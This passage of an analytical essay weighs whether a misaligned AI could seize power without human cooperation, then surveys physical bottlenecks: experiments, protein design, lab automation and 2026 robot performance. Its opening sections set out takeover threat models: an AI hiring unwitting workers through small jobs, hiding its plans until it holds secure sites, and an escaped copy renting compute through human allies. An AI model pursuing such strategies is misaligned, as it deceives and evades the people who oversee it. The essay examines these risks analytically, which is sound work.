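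One reply is that an AI could split the work into small, ordinary jobs at ordinary pay, so nobody would have to agree to help it take over the world. One person would rent out a warehouse, another would deliver equipment and a third would plug it in.

People hired by an AI might not know they were working for one. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected 303 listings from RentAHuman in February 2026. The site's data labelled 300 of the posters "human", including all 99 that had used channels meant for software. People sometimes use those channels too, so neither the researchers nor the workers could tell how many of the 99 were AI agents. Luna didn't tell job applicants at the outset that their boss would be an AI, although it admitted this to one who remarked that its camera was off.

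These replies are more convincing for errands than for industry. Someone putting up flyers needs to know very little, but a chip factory needs experienced staff who work together for years and would notice if their instructions stopped making sense. An AI would probably do better to gain control of the companies that already employ them. The engineers would then carry on with their usual work for their usual pay, and refusing would mean giving up a good job because of a suspicion about head office. But if they became convinced that the suspicion was right, a few thousand specialists could stop a lot of production without everyone else joining them, as long as nobody else knew how to do their work.

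Karnofsky accepts that if everyone could see what the AIs were planning, people could attack or shut down the few places that held most of the servers. So the AIs would have to behave well until they had secure sites of their own. After that, they might have enough weapons and human allies to make governments hesitate to attack them, as governments do with many small countries today. He expects some warning signs but doubts that they would come in time, because AIs, like human rebels, would tend to keep quiet until they thought they could win. He also doesn't think rival AIs would protect people if the AIs had more in common with one another than with their owners.

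He thinks allowing only a few AIs to run wouldn't remove the danger. One that escaped could find a handful of allies, rent computers through them and start copying itself. From outside, this might look like people running an investment firm.

The disagreement therefore depends partly on when people would realise what was happening. Refusal could be a strong defence against an AI they recognised as an enemy, but they would have little reason to refuse one that seemed to be a good employer. Refusing would also become harder as people came to rely on AI, since cutting the power might stop their own hospitals and food deliveries. Andon's arrangements make refusal easier than usual, because the shop workers know that their boss is an AI, researchers monitor its messages to them, and their wages don't depend on its judgement. Someone who collects a parcel for a stranger on RentAHuman may have none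 of these protections.

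## How far design can go without physical experiments

An AI with willing workers or capable robots would still need to know what to have them build. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Cotra's prediction that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI would improve very fast once it had taken over AI research, but says that hardly anyone has estimated how hard particular technologies would be to develop, even for a billion expert AIs. Cotra's prediction assumes that the main limit on technological progress is a shortage of clever workers. If progress is also limited by slow experiments, extra intelligence will help much less.

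### Why mathematics needs no laboratory

AI made great advances in mathematics in 2026 without any laboratory. Each step of a proof must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules, and a computer can check every step if the proof is written in a suitable formal language. An AI can therefore try an argument, find that it fails and try another inside a data centre. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) contrasts this with biology, where most advances depend on someone carrying out an experiment.

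A computer can't calculate everything about chemistry and machinery in advance, even though scientists know the underlying physical laws well. An exact calculation of how a molecule's electrons behave becomes unmanageable as the molecule grows, so chemists have to approximate. A simulation also includes only what its makers thought to put in. It won't show that a supplier's powder is impure or that a bearing wears out in dusty air unless somebody has already measured those things.

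Calculation can still show what is possible long before anyone tests it. Epoch AI gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it picked successes. Both men also relied on the physics of motion and gravity, which was already very well understood, and other people had to build and test the engines.

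### A formula for bottlenecks

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the rest of the job allows. Amdahl's law, as engineers now call it, is

overall speed-up = 1/(s + (1 − s)/k)

where s is the share of the work that nobody can speed up and k is the speed-up of everything else.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 30 days of experiments and 70 days of thinking, so s is 0.3. If an AI thinks ten times as fast as the people it replaces, the thinking takes 7 days and the whole project takes 37, a speed-up of 2.7 times. Even if the AI thought infinitely fast, the project would still take 30 days, so the speed-up cannot exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

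In some real projects, faster thinking would save much less time. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory in Boston to find a cheaper recipe for making a protein outside living cells. Analysing the data and proposing new experiments took about an hour per cycle, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. The reactions then had to incubate for about 20 hours. Even if those were the only two steps, an infinitely fast model would have shortened a cycle by less than 5%. The six rounds took six months, so the model's thinking time was a tiny share of the total.

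People who expect more from superintelligence can reply that the formula treats the amount of experimental work as fixed. A better thinker might need fewer experiments, because it would choose more informative ones and skip those whose results it could predict. In the 100-day project, the possible speed-up then looks like this:

| Experimental work needed | Thinking 10× faster | Thinking 100× faster | Unlimited thinking speed |
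|---|---|---|---|
| As much as now | 2.7× | 3.3× | 3.3× |
| A third as much | 5.9× | 9.3× | 10× |
| A tenth as much | 10× | 27× | 33× |

Once an AI can think quickly, choosing better experiments matters far more than thinking even faster. With enough equipment, it could also run many experiments at once, and only those that depend on earlier results would have to wait.

But some single experiments take a long time. Lee worries about robots whose elbow motors wear out. The obvious way to learn whether a motor lasts ten years is to run it for ten years. Engineers shorten such tests by running parts hotter or under heavier loads, then estimating how long they would last in normal use. A cleverer engineer would make better estimates, but would still need to check them against some parts that had aged in normal use.

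### How few experiments are enough?

Laboratories already use software to choose experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the usual cycle in a "self-driving" laboratory, where an algorithm models what is known, selects the next experiment and sends it to automated equipment. One common method, Bayesian optimisation, estimates how good each untested option is likely to be and how uncertain that estimate is, then selects options that look promising or would be highly informative.

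OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio tested how well GPT-5 could improve a routine procedure for joining pieces of DNA and getting them into harmless bacteria. GPT-5 proposed 8 to 10 variants of the joining step in each round, human scientists carried them out, and the best results went into the next prompt. After five rounds and 44 variants, the best version was 2.6 times as efficient as the standard one. GPT-5 also suggested 13 changes to the step that gets DNA into the bacteria, and the best of these made that step 36 times as efficient. Together, the two changes raised the yield 79-fold.

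That is a large gain from 57 trials. The Boston project tested 29,527 mixtures and cut the cost of the protein by 40%, from $698 to $422 a gram. The roughly 500-fold difference in the number of trials doesn't measure how well the model chose its experiments, because other researchers had already spent years improving the protein recipe. The DNA procedure apparently still had an easy improvement left, since most of the gain came from a simple change in how the scientists prepared the cells.

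The DNA project also shows why a good guess needs checking. The scientists measured each variant only once during the search, and many of the top eight did worse when retested. A very intelligent AI might have been more suspicious of the first results, but it would have needed the repeat measurements to know which ones to trust.

### Predicting and designing proteins

Predicting protein shapes is the best example of calculation replacing laboratory work. A protein's folded shape largely determines what it does, and finding one shape by experiment could take months or years. In a blind contest in 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins with close to experimental accuracy, using little more than their amino-acid sequences and those of related proteins. Outeiral (2026) calls AlphaFold 2 the most significant advance in computational biology this century.

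AlphaFold 2 learned from around 170,000 protein structures that scientists had measured over several decades. It made many later experiments unnecessary because people had already done so many and published the results in one format. To predict how robot joints wear, for example, an AI system would first need somebody to collect the data.

AI systems may be able to learn more from existing records, though. Callaway (2026) reported on a newer prediction tool from Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's drug-design sister company. Gabriele Corso, who leads a rival project, doubted that the tool's performance came from secret data and thought there were "a lot of improvements" still to make with the public data.

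Protein design starts with a job and works back to a shape and sequence that will do it. Specialised AI models have done this for some years. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that general-purpose language models could design new proteins using only reasoning and code.

In the main laboratory test, researchers gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins and marked where a small new protein should attach to each. GPT-6.2 wrote code to generate shapes for the new proteins. A specialised model then proposed amino-acid sequences for those shapes, and other models helped to choose which candidates to make. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 candidates and that 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their targets. Of those 35,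 18 bound to one target and only one bound to another.

Reported rates are higher for specialised models. The Context's *Biohub's Protein World Model* (2026) gives 36 to 88% for small binding proteins designed with a model from the research organisation Biohub. These percentages are hard to compare because teams define binding differently, and a team that filters its candidates more strictly will test fewer failures. In a separate test, GPT-6.2 did some of the specialised models' work itself by proposing sequences for three new shapes, and 14 of 107 proteins bound.

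UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* notes that some scientists suspect language models partly reproduce proteins from their training data. OpenAI points to two sequences that its model proposed for the same new shape. They differed at 44 positions, yet both showed signs of binding. This makes simple copying less likely, but it doesn't show how well the model would do with a protein unlike any in nature.

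Anthropic's Claude has also designed binding proteins with little human input. For most targets, it had a higher success rate than human entrants in public design contests, according to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*. Claude had access to the human entries for four of the six contests, but it was told not to start from existing designs.

### From binding to a working machine

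A protein binds when it attaches to a particular place on another molecule. Designing one to do this is hard, but useful because many drugs work by blocking a site on a protein. Kasanmascheff points out in *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets* that a protein can bind to its target without changing the target's activity. To judge whether the designs described there could become drugs, researchers would still have to learn how stable they are, what else they stick to and what they do in the body.

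The molecular machines in Yudkowsky's scenario would also need parts that grip and let go in the right order, get energy from somewhere and repeat the cycle many times without jamming. The November tests measured none of this, so they support only the first steps toward such machines.

An 11% success rate might still be good enough for parts that designers can test separately. On average, they would test about nine candidates for each one that worked, or about 46 for a device with five parts. If they could test only the finished device, and each part had an independent 11% chance of working, they would need about 65,000 attempts on average. This is why engineers test components before assembling them. Parts that work separately may still interfere with one another once assembled.

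### Laboratories that run themselves

If an AI can't avoid experiments, it could have robots do them faster. A chemist working by hand rarely manages more than about ten organic reactions a day, according to *Infrastructure First* (2026), which also cites an automated system that can make up to 6,048 thin films a day. Making a film is much simpler than running most organic reactions, so comparing these figures exaggerates the advantage of automation. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a system that tested 30 catalysts in two hours. At the University of Liverpool, a mobile robot carries samples between a reactor and an analytical instrument and cleans the reactor between runs. Its results match a human chemist's, and its developers calculate that with several reactors it could produce 12 times as much in a week.

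The Boston laboratory tested an average of about 160 different mixtures a day over the six months. Robotic arms and a track moved plates between machines that dispensed liquids, kept the reactions warm and measured how much protein they made. People prepared the ingredients and loaded and unloaded the machines. They also bought extra chemicals that GPT-5 suggested, and changed some of the stock solutions because solids were forming in them. When GPT-5 at one point specified a negative amount of water, technicians noticed and ran the experiments anyway, at a slightly larger volume.

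It is hard to say how much of the 40% saving came from GPT-5. The biggest improvement came after the researchers gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access and the paper describing the record it was trying to beat. But *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) notes that Ginkgo's staff improved the DNA and the cell extract around the same time. People also chose the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) states that the work needed human oversight and that nobody had yet shown that the gains would carry over to other proteins.

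The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes solid materials by mixing powders and baking them. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that the lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. It runs overnight with nobody in the room, but a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty container can stop it. A graduate student then gets a message, looks through the lab's cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely.

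*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes "dark" laboratories as meant to handle their own faults but still not good at recovering from them. Data centres have a similar problem when a pump breaks.

One-off experiments are another difficulty. Ashu Singhal, co-founder of the laboratory software company Benchling, estimates that they make up about a third of all experiments and may never repay the cost of automating them, according to R&D World's *Benchling bets lab automation can ground AI co-scientists in the physical world*. He therefore expects people to stay in the laboratory. Like Lee's argument about the last 1% of a factory job, this one depends on cost and would lose its force if general-purpose robots became cheap. An AI without human help would have to automate these experiments whatever the cost.

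### The dispute over the A-Lab's new materials

A laboratory can also produce results faster than people can check them. According to Chemistry World, the A-Lab's team announced in 2023 that it had made 41 new compounds in 58 attempts over 17 days, running 21 experiments a day. The laboratory identified its products by shining X-rays through the powder and using software to match the resulting pattern to a predicted crystal.

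Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined each product and concluded that none was new. They thought the software had misidentified most of the products because it looked for evidence of a new material without properly ruling out known ones. The predictions also placed each element at its own set of positions in the crystal, but in real crystals different elements often share positions at random. About two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known materials with this kind of disorder.

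The A-Lab's team later rechecked the X-ray patterns by hand. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues stand by 36 of 40 identifications and call the other four inconclusive. They explain that they had used "new" to mean new to their prediction platform, not necessarily to science.

The two groups still disagree about how many products the software got right. But the original headline claim no longer stands, and people needed months of work to examine what robots had made in 17 days. In terms of Amdahl's law, automating the experiments had made checking the bottleneck. Better AI could speed up much of the checking, since some of the mistakes were errors of reasoning that a good chemist would have caught.

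### What intelligence cannot work out

Other mistakes come from missing information. Leeman and colleagues point out that different crystals can produce the same X-ray pattern. A superintelligence that saw only the pattern could list the possible crystals and say which was most likely, but it would need another kind of measurement to be sure which one was in the sample.

Differences in starting conditions cause similar problems. In the DNA project, some of the best-looking reactions seemed to depend on small differences in the state of the bacteria or in how someone handled the DNA. In the early Boston experiments, measurements of the same mixture on the same plate often varied by more than 40%. An AI could not learn from a textbook what condition a particular tube of cells is in on a given day.

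In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so even very good measurements soon stop being enough to predict what will happen. Suppose the error in a prediction doubles every second. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times as precisely extends the prediction by only about ten seconds, because ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand. Another thousandfold improvement adds another ten seconds. More computing power doesn't help if the measurements aren't precise enough. Weather is chaotic, and meteorologists generally put the limit for useful day-by-day forecasts at around two weeks.

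This limit rarely prevents good engineering, because engineers rarely need that kind of prediction. Nobody can predict where each eddy in the air around a wing will be, but designers can predict the average lift well enough to build an aeroplane. They also choose designs in which small errors stay small. Clarke's satellites work because gravity is predictable over the periods that matter and small thrusters can correct the drift. Similarly, a thermostat can keep a room warm without a weather forecast because it responds to the room's current temperature.

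Chaos and missing information matter more when a plan depends on one particular outcome far in the future, such as how a crowd will react or where the wind will carry something. A planner can often measure and correct as events unfold, but that requires sensors and actuators in the right places and a plan that can survive some mistakes.

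## What robots can and cannot do in 2026

General-purpose robots are the most flexible actuators an AI could use, because they can change jobs without an engineer rebuilding them. In 2026 they can fold a shirt they have never handled or load metal parts for a whole shift. But they are slower than people at most jobs and fail more often, and they depend on people to train and repair them.

### From camera to motor

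The leading robots run on a robot foundation model, a large neural network that is trained on many tasks and robots and turns camera images and instructions into movements. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes in detail a model that the company Physical Intelligence announced in April 2026.

The model takes in recent images from several cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "open the fridge door". Its largest part began as an ordinary AI model for interpreting pictures and text. A smaller network, the "action expert", uses that interpretation to produce a short sequence of commands for the joints. The robot carries out the start of the sequence, then the model uses new images to produce another.

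The action expert has to produce one movement even when several would work. If half the people who demonstrated a task reached around a cup from the left and half from the right, the average of their movements would knock the cup over. So the network starts from random numbers and refines them into one complete movement instead of averaging.

For longer jobs, a separate model splits the work into steps. An image generator can also draw what the cameras should see once the next step is done. The picture can show how the gripper should hold the handle, which the instruction "open the fridge door" doesn't specify.

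The inputs to π0.7 don't include touch, but some robots do have touch sensors. According to Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, Figure 03 has them in its hands, along with cameras in its palms. Figure 03 is a humanoid, a robot with a roughly human shape that is meant to work in places and with tools built for people.

### Demonstration, simulation and practice

Robots learn mostly from demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the images and movements, and a neural network learns to predict what the person did next. Collecting demonstrations is slow, so developers look for other data. Physical Intelligence also trained its π0.7 model on first-person videos of people, material from the web, and recordings of robots' own attempts, including failures.

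Failures in the training data would normally teach a model bad habits, so Ai and colleagues labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. Operators can then ask the robot for fast, top-quality work. The model kept improving as the team added more data of lower average quality, whereas extra data could make it worse if the labels were left out.

Robots can practise in simulation without breaking anything, but simulations leave out much of what goes wrong in a factory. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes how the Chinese company Leju trained humanoids to load parts at ZhaoFeng, a maker of wheel bearings. Simulated data could bring a model's score to only 30 to 60, and data from real robots in a training area could bring it to about 80. To get the success rate above 98%, Leju needed recordings from the production line, which had oil stains,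 changing light and badly placed parts.

Robots also learn by trial and error, through training that reinforces successful actions. At ZhaoFeng, the robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps to learn to hold the parts steadily. Physical Intelligence reports a method that improves precise movements with a few hours of such practice.

Real-world training data is scarce. City News Service estimates that a general-purpose model needs tens of millions of hours of data and that about 500,000 hours are available worldwide. A training centre in Cixi, China, with 40 robots should produce a little over 90 hours a day, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). At that rate, the centre would take about 300 years to collect ten million hours. But 10,000 robots in ordinary jobs, each working 2,000 hours a year, would produce 20 million hours in one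 year. The shortage could therefore end quickly if robots became useful enough for companies to buy in large numbers and those companies shared their recordings.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that perception and movement are harder for machines than reasoning. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) recalled that by the early 1970s reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, while robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Twenty years later, his university had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but a machine to move the pieces would still have been complicated and unreliable.

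Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at seeing and moving, and perhaps less than 100,000 years at abstract thought. People barely notice the older skills because everyone has them. Moravec expected general-purpose robots in factories and offices between 2000 and 2010, but useful ones are late. He expected robots that could reason like people between 2030 and 2040, and AI's reasoning has arrived earlier than that.

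The paradox also applies within robotics. Speakers at a December 2025 conference pointed out that humanoids could do backflips but often struggled with stairs or a glass of water (Fortune, 2025). A backflip mainly requires a robot to control its own body, which engineers can simulate well. To pick up a glass, the robot must also handle an object whose weight and slipperiness it doesn't know in advance.

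In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges, including using a key and turning a sock inside out. He expected them to take years. Within months, Physical Intelligence had completed 11, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. A challenge counted as completed if the robot managed it at least once. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) gives an average success rate of 52%, after training on less than nine hours of new data for most tasks.

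Physical Intelligence also gave the same kind of task-specific training to a general model for pictures and text that had no earlier robot training. This model never completed a task, and on average it got 9% of the way through. The company concludes that Moravec's paradox results largely from a lack of data on physical tasks. The web is full of mathematics, but nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan, and few people could write them. This explains why AI's rapid progress in mathematics hasn't carried over to robots, and suggests that more data would help.

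General models are more useful for supervising robots. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which one model talks to people, plans the steps and checks whether each has worked, while another controls the motors. The planning model can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. An AI that is very good at computer work could therefore already direct a robot, although the robot would still drop objects.

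Holson has since set harder challenges. One, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, is to take a bag of rubbish out through a door, down some steps and through a gate, then pull the bin to the kerb.

### Unfamiliar tasks and independent tests

A robot would be of little use in an emergency if it could do only what people had shown it. Physical Intelligence tested whether its π0.7 model could fold a T-shirt with a pair of large industrial arms, although all the model's folding data came from smaller, lighter robots. The model succeeded 80% of the time. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with the large arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control. The model used a different grip from the one in its training data, coming straight down on the cloth instead of at an angle.

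It did less well with long, unfamiliar jobs. It failed when simply asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, but it could follow a person's spoken directions, such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". The team then trained a planning model on those directions, and the robot did the job nearly as well without the person's help. The tasks weren't completely new, because similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in other groups' robot data.

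Independent tests show much weaker performance. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on three types of two-armed robot. Each model had ten attempts at each of 18 tasks, which included inserting tubes and storing something in a safe. The best model, Physical Intelligence's older π0.5, succeeded in 23 of 180 attempts (12.8%), while skilled people steering the same arms succeeded every time.

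Chen and colleagues also tested 30 models on 42 simulated tasks. The best model succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 76% for people. Models did worst with open-ended instructions, where none succeeded more than 2% of the time, while people succeeded about 80% of the time.

These tables date from 3 July 2026 and don't include π0.7 or Gemini Robotics 2, so they probably understate what the best models can do. The tasks were also meant to be difficult, whereas a company can choose tasks that suit its robot. Small changes of setting can also matter. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that robot models usually cope better with new lighting or backgrounds than with a moved camera or different starting positions.

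Google DeepMind's own figures for Gemini Robotics 2, released on 30 July, are uneven too. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a humanoid picked things up from a shelf 76.3% of the time but from the floor only 45.7%. With a five-fingered hand, it succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, which makes sense because screwing a bulb in requires lining up the thread first.

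### Humanoids at work

Factories get much higher success rates by giving each robot a narrow job. At ZhaoFeng, 15 Leju humanoids at 15 workstations load more than ten types of part. They succeed over 98% of the time, but take 35 to 40 seconds per part, compared with about 15 seconds for a skilled worker and as little as 10 for a fixed robot arm. ZhaoFeng uses humanoids because a fixed arm is hard to adapt when a production line keeps switching products.

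City News Service adds that in a year the robots worked about 1,000 hours and handled over 60,000 parts. At their usual speed, 60,000 parts would take 600 to 700 hours, so the 1,000 hours is probably their combined total. That would be less than 70 hours per robot, or about two weeks of full-time work. The success rate is impressive, but the trial is much smaller than "a year in operation" suggests.

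BMW ran a more intensive trial in Spartanburg, South Carolina. According to BMW Group, the humanoid Figure 02 worked ten-hour shifts on weekdays in 2025, placing sheet-metal parts for welding. Over ten months it moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours and helped build more than 30,000 cars. That is 125 full shifts, or about six months of weekdays, which matches the six months of daily running the robot's maker describes.

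Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists the targets for its robot's trial at BMW. Each cycle of three parts had to take at most 84 seconds, with over 99% of cycles placed correctly and no human interventions during a shift. Neither Figure nor BMW says how often the robot met these targets. BMW called the trial a success and moved on to the newer Figure 03, which sorts parts into trolleys. In August 2026, BMW's logistics chief in Spartanburg said the robots were "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*.

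Robots can be faster than people at jobs that suit them. Xinhua reports that the G2 robot cuts screw threads in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. In another trial, it completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. Robots from the company Aitu separate pieces of fabric with 97% success, but only for one product and one type of cloth. Aitu's general manager says humanoids can do individual processes well but can't run a whole production flow without people.

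Robots also help to make robots. UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou, China, opened on 12 September 2026 with a planned capacity of 10,000 humanoids a year, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026). Khaama Press reports that robots with cameras and touch sensors pick up and install small components, while others carry materials. People work beside them, and UBTECH hasn't disclosed how much the robots do alone, as the Latvian site Mixnews points out. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close the plant is to running without people.

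### Why 98% is not enough

Even with a 98% success rate per step, the risk of failure compounds over a long job, as it does in molecular assembly. If each step succeeds with probability p, and failures are independent, a job of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success at each step | Job of 50 steps | Job of 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 36% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 61% |
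| 99.99% | 99.5% | 95% |

Replacing a data centre's cooling pump could easily take fifty steps, counting every screw and cable. A robot with ZhaoFeng's success rate would finish about one replacement in three without a mistake.

A robot that can recover from mistakes is much more likely to finish a long job. Suppose it always notices a failed step and can try it once more with the same chance of success. Each step then succeeds 99.96% of the time, and the fifty-step job succeeds 98% of the time. A robot that checks its work may therefore not need 99.99% reliability at each movement. But a second attempt doesn't help if the first one snapped a connector or flooded the floor, and a robot that often fails for the same reason will probably fail again.

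A factory can tolerate many failures because someone is there to deal with them. At a success rate of exactly 98%, each ZhaoFeng robot would fail about once every half hour, and with all 15 running, the workshop would have a failure about every two minutes. One person could perhaps handle that many, but an AI without human help would need other robots to do it.

Very high reliability is also hard to demonstrate. After 2,283 tasks without an error, a statistician could be 95% confident only that the G2's error rate was below about one in 760. Showing that it was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tasks without an error, or 13 perfect shifts in a row, and the result would apply only to that job.

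### Brains or bodies?

Forecasters who disagree about when AI could manage without people also disagree about whether robots mainly lack good control or good hardware. Remote control helps separate the two because a person controls the robot while the hardware stays the same. In Chen and colleagues' tests, people operating robot arms remotely got perfect results, while the best model succeeded one time in eight with the same arms. The hardware was therefore good enough for those tasks, and the model's failures came from poor control.

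The test used only tasks that people could do with those arms, though, so it can't show what the arms are incapable of. In shirt folding, the model had already matched people using the same arms for the first time, and both failed about one time in five, which suggests that the hardware may also be a limit. Practice would improve the operators' results, but at some point further improvement would require better arms or hands.

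Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks the most serious gap is touch. In a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that companies can't teach robots to use their hands by showing them videos of people, because a video doesn't record what the hands felt. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. People with numb fingertips fumble when they try to pick up and light a match, even though they can see it. AI learned speech and images from huge collections of recordings, but no comparable collection exists for touch.

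Other sensors may compensate for a missing sense of touch. A camera on the wrist or in the palm can see a cloth slipping, and the robot can detect contact when a motor has to push harder than expected. π0.7 folds shirts using only cameras and joint positions. People steering a robot arm usually can't feel what its gripper is touching either, yet they did all 18 of Chen and colleagues' tasks.

This is a good answer for tasks where the camera has a clear view and there is time to correct mistakes. It is weaker for work inside a machine, where the hand hides the part. Such work includes the unseen connectors that Binder expects to defeat today's robots. Brooks is probably right that touch matters for skilled repair, but much useful work doesn't need it. His argument is also partly about touch data, and companies that put touch sensors in working robots will start to collect it.

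More complicated hands haven't yet produced better results. Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded at precise insertion 89.6% of the time with a two-fingered gripper, but at sealing a ziplock bag only 40% of the time with a five-fingered hand, according to eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*. The tasks differ, so these figures don't directly compare the hands. But each extra joint gives the model more to control, and a good hand may be of little use until control improves.

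Some limits are physical. Physical Intelligence's robot couldn't turn a dress shirt right side out because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve. It couldn't peel an orange with its gripper, but it could with a metal tool. This supports Binder's point that the right attachment can replace a good hand.

A robot might not need legs. General Motors' product chief has said hands are useful in factories but "it's not clear that legs are". The humanoid BMW is testing in Leipzig moves on wheels.

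Batteries are a smaller problem than they were. Mixnews reports that UBTECH's Walker S2 has two batteries and can swap one at a charging station in about three minutes while the other keeps it running. This works well in a factory, but a robot repairing a power line far from the nearest station would have to carry spare batteries.

Wear is harder to assess because companies publish little about it. City News Service says the average time between failures of the ZhaoFeng robots meets the required standard, but doesn't say what that time is. Figure reports few hardware failures in its 1,250 hours at BMW. The forearm failed most often because its wiring, wrist motors and electronics shared a small, hot space. The company redesigned the wrist electronics for the next model. Even if a single robot worked all those hours, they would equal only about seven months of full-time human work.

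Robots that break down often could still maintain each other. If a robot runs for 500 hours between failures and each repair takes another robot 10 hours, repairs would take up 2% of the robots' working time. At 50 hours between failures, the share would be 20%, which would leave less time for other work but still be possible. The robots would fall behind only if repairs took longer than the time between failures.

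These are invented numbers for a case in which robots can do the repairs and have the parts. BMW, Figure and Leju don't describe any robot repairing another. Assembly is easier than repair because new parts arrive clean, undamaged and in a known order. Xinhua quotes a Chinese robotics professor who expects wider use of humanoids to create maintenance jobs for people.

### What driverless taxis still need from people

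Driverless taxis are the most mature robots that work among the public. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). A taxi has an easier physical task than a humanoid because it only has to steer, speed up and stop, and doesn't need to touch anything.

Waymo's cars can request advice from remote staff when the software is uncertain how to proceed. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that in February about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. The staff don't drive the cars, and the software can reject their advice. Tesla's remote staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

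Markey's office asked seven companies how often their cars needed remote assistance, and all seven refused to say. California's regulator does publish data for Waymo. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that its cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the state between July and September. That is about four stops for every 100 rides, or one every 206 miles. The total rose from the previous quarter because the cars drove more miles, while the rate per mile stayed the same.

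These requests come to about 73 an hour across California, which a few dozen people could handle. But the cars depend on the answers. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars are designed to pull over or otherwise stop safely if they can't reach remote staff in time. Federal investigators also found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

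AI could plausibly take over much of this work, since it consists of looking at camera images and answering questions. The rest of the support is physical. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has a special team in the United States that handles collisions, deals with the police and arranges towing. In San Francisco, stuck cars have occasionally needed help from police officers or firefighters, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. People also clean the cars, change their tyres and repair them in depots. A better driving model would mean fewer collisions and stuck cars, but the cars would still need routine maintenance such as new tyres.

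## How much of the chip, power and mining industries runs without people

Driverless trucks hauled ore commercially years before driverless taxis carried passengers, and both need people for similar reasons. At some iron mines in Western Australia, staff in Perth supervise the trucks from more than a thousand kilometres away, and driverless trains take the ore to port. But people at these mines still change the tyres, rebuild the engines, load the explosives and unblock the crushers.

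Mining is the first stage of the AI production chain. Globaia's online atlas of the chain covers 109 stages and 394 sites. At 32 of the stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. Machines do most of the heavy or precise work at the mines, while people set up, clean and repair the machines. This division of labour is fairly typical of the later stages too.

### From quartz to lithography machines

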